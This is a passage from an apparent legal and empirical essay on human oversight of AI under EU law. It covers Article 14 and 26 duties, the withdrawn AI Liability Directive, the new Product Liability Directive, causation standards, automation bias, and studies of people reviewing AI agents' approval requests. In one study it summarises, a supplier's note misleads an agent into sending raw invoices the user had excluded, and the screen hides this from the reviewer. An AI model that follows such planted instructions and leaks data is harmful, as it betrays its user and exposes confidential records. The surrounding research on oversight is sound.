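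Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
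- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

Article 14 requires the provider to make these things possible, but it does not require the pharmacist to do any of them. A system can therefore comply fully even if the pharmacist approves every order without reading it.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Causation is also easier to prove than in the hospital that stops an order only if two pharmacists both object, because here one person's refusal to confirm is enough to block the decision. If both confirm a false match without checking it, neither can argue that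 the other's confirmation would have let the decision go ahead anyway, so the court only has to ask whether a careful check would have exposed the mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the AI system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

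The instructions could settle what counts as diligence before anyone is hurt. If they require someone at the hospital to compare the date of the kidney test with the date of the order, a court does not have to invent a lawful alternative afterwards. An instruction to "review each order" would be too vague for this. The pharmacist could cite the requirement of "necessary support" to argue against a pace of four hundred orders an hour, though deployers remain free to organise their own staff. The logs could show that the pharmacist approved the order in two seconds, but they may no longer exist if they are kept for only six months and the patient takes a year to find a lawyer.

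Authorities can fine providers and deployers for breaching these duties. An authority that fines a hospital for using an untrained overseer does not have to show that a trained one would have caught any error. In that respect the fine resembles an endangerment offence. The Act has no rule on who compensates an injured person, a gap the European Commission acknowledged in its liability proposal. An injured patient therefore has to sue under some other law, where causation is at issue.

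### When the duties apply

The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for the listed sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Software that calculates drug doses would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply to the pharmacist's hospital.

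The delay happened mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider sold a system before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. The exemption covers new copies too, so a private hospital could buy the drug-order system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the same version was on sale in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for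 regulated products where existing safety law gives equal protection.

Until these dates, the duties of an overseer come from national law, professional rules and the employment contract.

### Article 4 of the liability proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Its concern was that AI can stand between a careless act and the damage. If nobody can explain why a system produced a particular output, an injured person may be unable to prove that someone's carelessness led to it. Article 4 would have required courts to presume that link when three conditions were met:

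1. The defendant, or someone for whom the defendant is responsible, breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. That output or failure gave rise to the damage.

The claimant had to prove the breach and that the AI system's output caused the damage. But if the defendant ignored a court order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, the court would presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove. The second condition excluded purely formal breaches, such as failing to register with an authority.

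For high-risk systems, the proposal listed the breaches that could trigger the presumption of causation. Breaches by a provider included designing a system that people could not oversee effectively. Breaches by a deployer included failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, failing to suspend it when necessary, and giving it irrelevant data. The original text called deployers "users", but a 2024 version from the Council of the European Union changed the term to match the final AI Act.

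Suppose the instructions for the drug-order system require the hospital to compare each week's doses with earlier ones, and to suspend the system if they have drifted upwards. The hospital skips this review for a month, the doses drift upwards, and the system produces one that injures a patient. The patient proves that the hospital skipped the reviews and that the dose caused the injury. A proper review might well have led the hospital to suspend the system, so the second condition is probably also met. The court then presumes that the missed reviews led to the wrong dose.

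The hospital could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the error came from a software update installed an hour before the order, which no weekly review could have caught. It could also prevent the presumption from arising by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Complete logs would help the hospital show this, so the rule gave it a reason to keep them. But logs of what the software and staff did cannot establish what a reviewer would have noticed in a review that never took place.

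For AI systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the causal link would be excessively difficult. It applied to a private individual using AI for personal purposes only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

The Commission had also considered strict liability, under which the operator of certain AI systems pays for harm the systems cause, even if the operator was not careless. A court would then not need to ask what a diligent overseer would have caught. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics who responded to the Commission's consultation strongly supported this option, but most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission deferred the question to a review five years after the directive was due to take effect in national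 law.

### Between avoidability and risk increase

Like the avoidability approach, the presumption kept causation as a condition of liability, but under it the patient would have won some doubtful cases. The number of such cases depended on what the hospital had to prove to rebut the presumption. A recital, one of the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, mentions a defendant who shows that the breach "could not have caused the damage". If that were the only way to rebut the presumption, the patient would win whenever a review might have helped. This rule would be very close to Heinrich's version of risk increase, in which the careless person must prove that the harm was certain to happen anyway.

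But the recital gives this only as an example, and the proposal left the standard of proof to national law. In a country that decides civil claims on the balance of probabilities, the hospital could probably rebut the presumption by showing that, more likely than not, a review would have changed nothing. The table assumes that the three conditions are met.

| Chance that a review would have prevented the injury | No presumption, balance of probabilities | Presumption, rebutted on the balance of probabilities | Presumption, rebutted only by near-certain proof |
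|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Hospital wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |
| 40% | Hospital wins | Hospital wins | Patient wins |
| 60% | Patient wins | Patient wins | Patient wins |

If the hospital could rebut the presumption on the balance of probabilities, the presumption would matter only when the evidence was missing or evenly balanced. A patient who proved a 40% chance that the missed reviews would have prevented the harm would still lose, even though missing them clearly raised the risk. Under that standard, the proposal would have been much closer to requiring avoidability. But German civil courts ordinarily require conviction that leaves no reasonable doubt, so a hospital there would have needed to show far more than a 60% chance that the harm would have happened anyway. The same article would therefore have led to different verdicts in Germany and in Ireland, where the balance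 of probabilities applies.

The second condition is also less demanding than the but-for test. "Reasonably likely" must mean a lower standard of proof than the ordinary civil one, or the presumption would have helped claimants very little. And a breach can influence an output even if the injury would have happened without the breach.

The objection that the risk-increase theory lets courts convict people despite doubt has little force here. The proposal excluded criminal liability, and in a civil case any rule on the burden of proof determines which side loses if doubt remains.

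### When AI only advises

According to Recital 15, the proposal did not need to cover damage that follows from a human assessment and a human act or omission, where the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to the human, so proving causation is no harder than without AI. A radiologist who considers the software's result and then signs a report would normally fall within this exclusion.

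The Commission was right that opaque software is not the obstacle in such a case. But proving what a careful radiologist would have seen was already very hard before AI. Software can make it harder, because the patient may now have to show how the radiologist would have read the scan without a misleading suggestion on the screen.

The pharmacist is a borderline case. The software drafted the order and the pharmacist had to decide whether to approve it, which looks like advice followed by a human act. But someone who approves an order in two seconds without reading it has hardly assessed it, and the patient could argue that the software in effect set the dose. On that argument, the presumption would be available against an overseer who approves the output without considering it, but not against one who considers it and makes a mistake.

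Even if the argument succeeded, the order of events would probably defeat the claim. The presumption links the breach to the AI system's output, but the system had already produced the wrong dose when the pharmacist failed to read it, so that failure could not have influenced the output. Two judges in the Bemba appeal made a similar point about commanders who fail to report crimes that have already happened.

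The weekly review is different because it should have taken place before the system produced the harmful dose. An overseer who sees doses gradually rising and tells nobody also fails before that point. The presumption therefore suited claims about failures to monitor a system over time, and would have done little for someone injured because an overseer failed to check one particular output.

### The withdrawal

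The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October, after a Commission meeting in July, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The official reason was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach, Euronews (2025) reported.

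The announcement came just after a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Poland, which chaired the member states' negotiations in the first half of 2025, had nevertheless expressed interest in continuing with the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

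IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. In 2022 the Commission had used the same concern to justify the proposal, predicting that without it member states would each adapt their own liability laws. Virkkunen was partly right, because countries could have kept rules more favourable to claimants and would have applied the presumption under different standards of proof. But withdrawing the directive removes the minimum that national laws would have shared, without making them more alike.

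Calls for simpler digital regulation also contributed to the withdrawal, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The EU's new product liability rules do not fill the resulting gap because they are aimed at manufacturers. A patient who sues a hospital for ignoring instructions to monitor its software therefore depends on national law. The withdrawal changes much less for an overseer who approves an order without reading it, since the presumption would probably not have applied.

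### National law and the new Product Liability Directive

Under national fault rules, the injured person generally has to prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. Some countries already make exceptions that go further than the withdrawn proposal. Under section 630h of the German Civil Code, a court presumes that a gross error in medical treatment caused the patient's injury if it was the kind of error that can cause such an injury. German courts don't apply this presumption if the error is extremely unlikely to have caused the injury.

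Approving a dangerous drug order without reading it might well count as a gross error. If it did, a 22% chance that reading the order would have prevented the injury could be enough for full compensation, because 22% is hardly "extremely unlikely". A German criminal court would not attribute the injury to the pharmacist given the same 22% chance.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the new directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they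 can.

The new directive contains several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

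A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act could help establish a defect, but only once that article applies to the system. Software sold in 2027 may therefore come under the new liability rules while its provider still has no duty under the AI Act to make the software easy to oversee.

Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient when a defect and a third party's act or omission, such as an overseer's carelessness, together cause the damage. National law may let the manufacturer reclaim part of the money from the third party. If using a three-week-old kidney test makes the drug-order system defective, the patient can recover full compensation from the software company even though the pharmacist never read the order.

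The patient needs to choose the defect carefully. If the only alleged defect is a missing warning on the screen, the company can argue that this pharmacist would not have read it. The rule about third parties does not help the patient rebut this, because it applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage. The calculation from the old test is a much safer basis for the claim, because the wrong dose came directly from it.

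| What the patient needs to link | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's failure to monitor, and a later wrong dose | Presumed under the three conditions | Not covered |
| Pharmacist's failure to read an order, and the injury | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Defect in the software, and the injury | No presumption | Presumed in some cases |

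The new directive also applies to certain other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers, but not to a hospital that merely uses the software or to its pharmacist. The patient's compensation may therefore depend much less on the overseer's diligence in future, but anyone who wants to hold the overseer responsible must still prove what diligence would have achieved.

### Proving that automation bias made the difference

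A patient might instead blame the hospital or the software company for failing to counter automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 gives providers the duty to enable awareness of this bias, although many of its causes arise where the deployer uses the system. The software company that designs the screen cannot shorten a pharmacist's shift or reduce the number of orders. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty for the causes they control, and that telling overseers about the bias in a notice is not enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

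Proving that the bias occurred is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely shows it, because psychologists usually detect a bias by comparing many decisions, mostly in experiments. A pharmacist who reads an order and accepts the wrong dose may have trusted the software too much, been interrupted, or not known the drug well. Restaging the work under controlled conditions could help distinguish these explanations, but would often be too slow and expensive for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, the information the overseer received and the times recorded for each decision.

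Sometimes people disagree about what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe hiring software whose provider treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have trusted the software too readily, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the selection fair. Under EU discrimination law, a rate below 80% does not settle whether the selection was fair. The right decision is easier to identify for the drug order, because doctors can work out the correct dose from the newer kidney test.

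Laux and Ruschemeier warn that encouraging overseers to distrust the software can lead them to reject correct outputs, as the second readers in Strasbourg sometimes did.

The patient does not need to prove automation bias if the pharmacist never read the order. The bias matters when the pharmacist read the order and the patient argues that better training or a better screen would have changed the decision. Supporting that argument requires comparing catch rates again, this time with and without the improvement.

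Suppose pharmacists who read orders carefully catch 30% of wrong doses on the ordinary screen, and 45% on a screen that makes them enter their own dose before seeing the software's. They would catch 50% more errors with the second screen. But it would have prevented only about 21% (0.15/0.70) of the injuries that occur with the ordinary screen, assuming it never causes a pharmacist to miss an error they would otherwise have caught. A patient who must prove causation on the balance of probabilities would therefore probably lose, even against a hospital that had tested both screens and negligently chosen the worse one.

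## Reviewers of AI output and AI agents: what attention can catch

Comparing two drug-order screens requires knowing the catch rate of each, and researchers have begun to measure such rates for people who review AI agents. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, editing them and sending emails. Many agents pause for a person's approval before a step with outside consequences. Suppose a company employs a reviewer to answer 400 approval requests a day. One afternoon the reviewer approves a batch without reading it, and the agent sends confidential records to someone who should not have them.

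Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Attention cannot help when the screen conceals the error or when nobody can stop the action.

### Errors that the screen conceals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note misleads the agent, which copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request, however carefully they read it, cannot tell that the file contains what the user ruled out.

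The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke the user's instructions. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions stopped | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
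| Also the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the short description approved 66 of 120 forbidden actions, and those with the full log approved 39. If the groups were otherwise alike, and the log never leads anyone to approve an action they would have stopped without it, then 27 of the 66 wrong approvals (41%) were due to missing information. The reviewer does not choose what the screen shows, so those approvals count against whoever designed it. Spelling out the combined effect had a less certain benefit. After statistical adjustment, doing so reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

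Uninformative approval requests also cause problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and identifies 31 in which the request gave the user too little information. Requests typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

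A reviewer could stop concealed errors by rejecting every request they do not fully understand. That would also block much harmless work, so it is a poor choice of lawful alternative unless the role requires it. If the company's rules require reviewers to reject any file they cannot open, approving one is a lapse, and following the rule would have prevented the leak.

An average catch rate can hide the difference between concealed and visible errors, as it did with glaring and subtle dosing errors. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach the reviewer, and the screen conceals the problem in 500 of them. A diligent reviewer stops 80% of the other 500, and a lapsing reviewer stops 20%. Across all 1,000, D is 0.4 and L is 0.1, so the attributable fraction is 0.3/0.9, or 33%. But the fraction is 75% for a visible error and zero for a concealed one. The company can usually tell which kind of error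 occurred by checking what the screen showed, which is much easier than working out what a person would have noticed.

### Errors in plain sight

People also miss errors when they have everything they need to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

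In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

| How far the participant got | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
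| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six cases in the first row are obvious lapses. In 14 cases, about a third, participants looked for a specific problem and still failed. The 23 general checks are harder to classify. Some participants just asked the agent to check its own work, and whether that counts as diligence depends on what the role requires.

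Taking D and L from this experiment could greatly overstate the attributable fraction. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 defects (65%) where they examined specific risks, and 2 of the other 31 (6%), which gives a fraction of about 63%. But people probably find it easier to think of the right test when a defect is easy, and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Some of the gap between 65% and 6% therefore comes from easier defects and better programmers.

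For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's sincere belief that they checked properly is therefore weak evidence that they did. The time a reviewer spent is better evidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the longer figure includes time spent on repairs.

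### Why people accept wrong output

These experiments suggest that automation bias, often described as laziness, has several causes, some of which affect careful people too. One is a system's past success. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and some said they stopped checking once a system had proved reliable. A visible failure may briefly prompt people to check again. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. However, those 11 cases came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

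Reviewers can also miss errors because wrong output can come with a convincing account of how the agent produced it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge answers from a web-search agent. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's method looked reasonable. The questions differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative.

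The researchers then built an improved checklist and tested it on 12 other employees. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. But overall accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%), and people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

Explanations written by AI can have a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely more on the AI's predictions, largely when those predictions were wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, and a human overseer was most needed, accuracy rose by only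 5.3 points, which could be chance.

Time pressure may make people defer more to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, a measure of how strongly participants relied on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. This modest increase does not show how many more errors they missed. Telling people that a decision is important may not help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice, though this was only a trend. Taking longer helped participants reject wrong advice but also made them reject more correct advice.

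If D is measured among careful people who see the same screen, a company lowers D when it adds an explanation that makes wrong output more convincing. Awkwardly, under the avoidability approach, this makes it harder to attribute harm even to a reviewer who never read the explanation.

### Hundreds of requests, few of them harmful

Half of the actions in Hossain's experiment were forbidden, but a reviewer of a reasonably good agent might see one harmful request in a hundred. Rarity makes errors easier to miss, as in cancer screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment, first reported in 2021, in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. One group judged 960 pictures, one in ten of which showed a cancerous cell. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even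 though the researchers had told them the proportion. Students missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common.

A majority vote among seven students did not help when cancerous cells were this rare, because when most people miss something, they outvote the few who notice it. In a later experiment on a commercial platform for labeling medical images, participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half, rather than a fifth, of the practice pictures they got feedback on were cancerous. These people were looking at cells, not an agent's errors, so the effect on reviewers of agents may be larger or smaller.

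The number of requests also limits what a reviewer can do. Hossain's volunteers took a median of 38.6 seconds to decide with the full log. At that pace, 400 requests take about 4.3 hours of uninterrupted work, and 800 take 8.6 hours. An employer who assigns 800 requests in an eight-hour shift makes it impossible to read them all properly, so whoever has the job will approve some requests unread.

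Many users approve requests without reading them. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer judged the agent reliable.

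### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

People may feel responsible for harm they could not have prevented. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied felt responsibility with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten videos of a flight. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and the drone handed over control. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

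A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups, in which the system left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash in all four groups. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated similar statements about the system and its developer, and statements about whether they had caused the crash, could have avoided it or could have foreseen it.

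Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood less about it. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt, so having one alternative was apparently enough to increase the feeling. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly between the groups with one and six actions, although Faas and colleagues summarise them as unchanged.

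Restricting the choice to one action also made participants faster and more accurate in the first nine flights. Restricting it to two or four actions did not improve accuracy. The AI system therefore made the drone safer only when the only choice left to participants was whether to reject its advice, which they very rarely did.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but the people with several actions to choose from felt more responsible, presumably because another action might have worked for all they knew. Feelings of responsibility seem to follow the choices a person appears to have, so a reviewer's guilt after an accident is poor evidence that they could have prevented it. The experiment is limited as evidence about real overseers because no one was hurt. The participants' written answers also suggest that they were paying attention, so the experiment does not show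 how people feel after a lapse. And since the support failed for everyone in the last flight, it does not show how they would have felt if the support had worked.

A reviewer of an agent usually sees one proposed action, as did the participants who felt least responsible. Rejecting every action did not save the drone, but rejecting an agent's request normally stops the action. The reviewer therefore has a real choice, provided they can see some reason on the screen to reject the request.

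### Two lapses and one leak

Suppose two of the company's reviewers, Ruth and Tom, each approve 20 requests unread. All of Ruth's are harmless, but one of Tom's leaks confidential records. The law often treats such people very differently. Whether they are equally to blame morally is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as a problem of moral luck.

The term comes from two papers, both called *Moral Luck*, that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Nagel starts from the idea that people are to blame only for what they control. Tom did not control which requests landed in his queue, so he seems no worse than Ruth. Yet we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian far more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. Nagel thinks ignoring outcomes would not resolve this conflict, because luck also affects people's circumstances and characters. If we excused people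 for everything that luck influences, we could blame them for almost nothing.

Williams was more interested in how people judge their own actions. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. A careful reviewer might reasonably feel it about an error nobody could have caught, but feeling it does not make the reviewer blameworthy.

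Other philosophers think that blame depends on the risk a person took. Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), compares a man who shoots someone dead with a man who fires the same shot but hits a passing bird. The killer is also responsible for a death, but Zimmerman does not think he is more to blame. On this view, Ruth and Tom are equally blameworthy. We may react more strongly to Tom because harm is often a sign of carelessness, but that is no reason to blame him more once we know they were equally careless.

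Luck matters much less when a lapse becomes a habit. Suppose one in 10,000 unread approvals does harm. A reviewer who approves 400 requests unread in one day has about a 4% chance of letting a harmful one through. Over a year with 250 such days, the same reviewer should expect to let through about ten. Two reviewers with the same bad habit will therefore have similar records, and a large difference between their records would suggest that their conduct differed too.

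Those who think outcomes matter can reply that Tom has something to answer for that Ruth does not, because people lost their privacy in his case. Susan Wolf takes a middle position in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001). She thinks equally careless people deserve equal blame, but that the one who did harm should accept a special connection to it. On this view, Tom should apologise and help to put things right, and there would be something wrong with him if he reacted like a bystander.

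If outcomes add to blame, we still have to decide which outcomes count against Tom. If the screen concealed the problem, reading the request would not have prevented the leak, so the leak is a weak reason to blame him more than Ruth. The outcome view therefore needs something like the avoidability test, and it leaves Tom's share of blame uncertain when nobody can tell whether attention would have helped. On the risk view, we can judge him by his lapse alone.

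The risk view of blame does not support courts adopting the risk-increase approach. Under that approach, a court would attribute the leak to Tom and nothing to Ruth, although they took the same risk. An endangerment offence fits the risk view better, since it would apply to both.

### Setting the terms before the agent acts

Reviewing an agent's actions one at a time may be the wrong way to oversee it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that if a person approves every step, the agent loses the independence that made it useful, but if the person looks only at overall patterns, they may notice a harm too late. They therefore propose that the principal, the person the agent works for, should also set the agent's terms in advance: its purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision to a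 human. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the terms.

Their example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines is declined for a good reason, but over a week it turns away mainly students who need supervision. A reviewer who approved each refusal separately could miss the harm, because it comes from the pattern of refusals.

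Baum and colleagues defend strict moral answerability, the view that the principal must answer for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation. The principal is to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what they did. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions against that kind of harm. The principal owes an explanation regardless of luck, but luck can affect whether it is a good one, because the terms may happen not to cover the case that arises.

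This account is about people who set an agent's terms, which a reviewer like Tom usually cannot do. Suppose the screen hid the file's contents, and Tom could not open the file, change the screen or restrict the agent. Then he had no chance to notice the danger or to guard against it earlier, so Kiener's argument gives no reason to make him answer for the leak. The manager who chose the screen and the agent's permissions could have guarded against it. Tom's position is worse if he had known for weeks that the screen never showed a file's contents and had told nobody.

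The account is harder to apply when the error was visible but easy to miss. Preventing leaks was Tom's job, so he owes an explanation, and he can neither justify nor excuse approving the request unread. Baum and colleagues would therefore allow us to blame him, but it is unclear whether we would be blaming him for not reading the request or for the leak. A person called to answer can also reply that the harm fell outside their role, or that the agent's action did not produce it. Neither reply fits Tom, whose point is that reading the request might have made no difference. The account also needs to let him admit the lapse but dispute that it contributed to the leak.

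Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that more responsibility for one person means less for another. The principal and the company that developed the agent can each be fully answerable for the same harm. This works well for explanations, because Tom's account of why he stopped reading does not excuse the manager from explaining the screen. The people whose records leaked can demand both explanations without first proving that an attentive reviewer would have stopped the agent. But they can be compensated only once for the same loss, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay.

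## What each approach means for the design of oversight roles

Liability for harms such as a leaked record or a wrong dose also affects how likely they are to happen again. Overseers who expect to pay for their lapses have a reason to be diligent, and employers who expect to pay have a reason to design the job well. How strong these incentives are depends on how courts treat causation.

### What a lapse costs the overseer

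Suppose the drug-order system makes a harmful error in 1 order out of 100, and each uncaught error costs €100,000. A diligent pharmacist catches 30% of these errors (D = 0.3) and a lapsing one catches 10% (L = 0.1). The average harm is then €700 per order with a diligent pharmacist and €900 with a lapsing one, so diligence saves €200 per order.

Assume for now that the pharmacist pays any compensation personally and that every injured patient sues. The attributable fraction, 22%, is below one half, so a civil court that follows the avoidability approach awards nothing. If the court imposes full liability for raising the risk, a lapsing pharmacist can expect to pay €900 per order. Under proportional liability the pharmacist pays 22% of that, or €200, which equals the expected harm that diligence would have prevented.

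This match holds for any catch rates. If p is the share of orders with a harmful error and H is the cost of each uncaught one, the expected payment for a lapse under proportional liability is

p × H × (1 − L) × (D − L)/(1 − L) = p × H × (D − L),

and the right-hand side is the harm that diligence prevents. The table adds a role with easier errors.

| Catch rates | Saving from diligence | Payment under avoidability | Payment under full liability for risk increase | Payment under proportional liability |
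|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0.3, L = 0.1 | €200 | €0 | €900 | €200 |
| D = 0.7, L = 0.2 | €500 | €800 | €800 | €500 |

Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, studied this problem with examples such as a lung cancer that might have come from medical X-rays, smoking or a chemical plant. He warned that a liability threshold, such as a 50% probability of causation, can distort behaviour because some people may face too little liability for the risks they create. This applies to a pharmacist whose attributable fraction is 22% on every order.

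Full liability can encourage diligence without making people too careful. A diligent pharmacist pays nothing, so the threat of paying €900 makes diligence the cheaper choice, provided the pharmacist knows what it requires. If the standard is vague, the pharmacist may spend far more than €200 worth of time on each order to avoid any accusation of carelessness.

Courts could make the same mistake when they set the standard. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the Learned Hand formula from American law. Under this formula, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. For an overseer, the relevant probability is how much the precaution reduces the chance of harm. A court that used the whole chance of harm instead would demand up to €900 worth of checking to prevent €200 of damage.

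Proportional liability also requires good estimates of D and L, and it works less well when victims do not sue. If only half sue, the pharmacist's expected payment falls to €100, which is too little. Under full liability, it would still be €450.

### When the employer pays or the sanction is criminal

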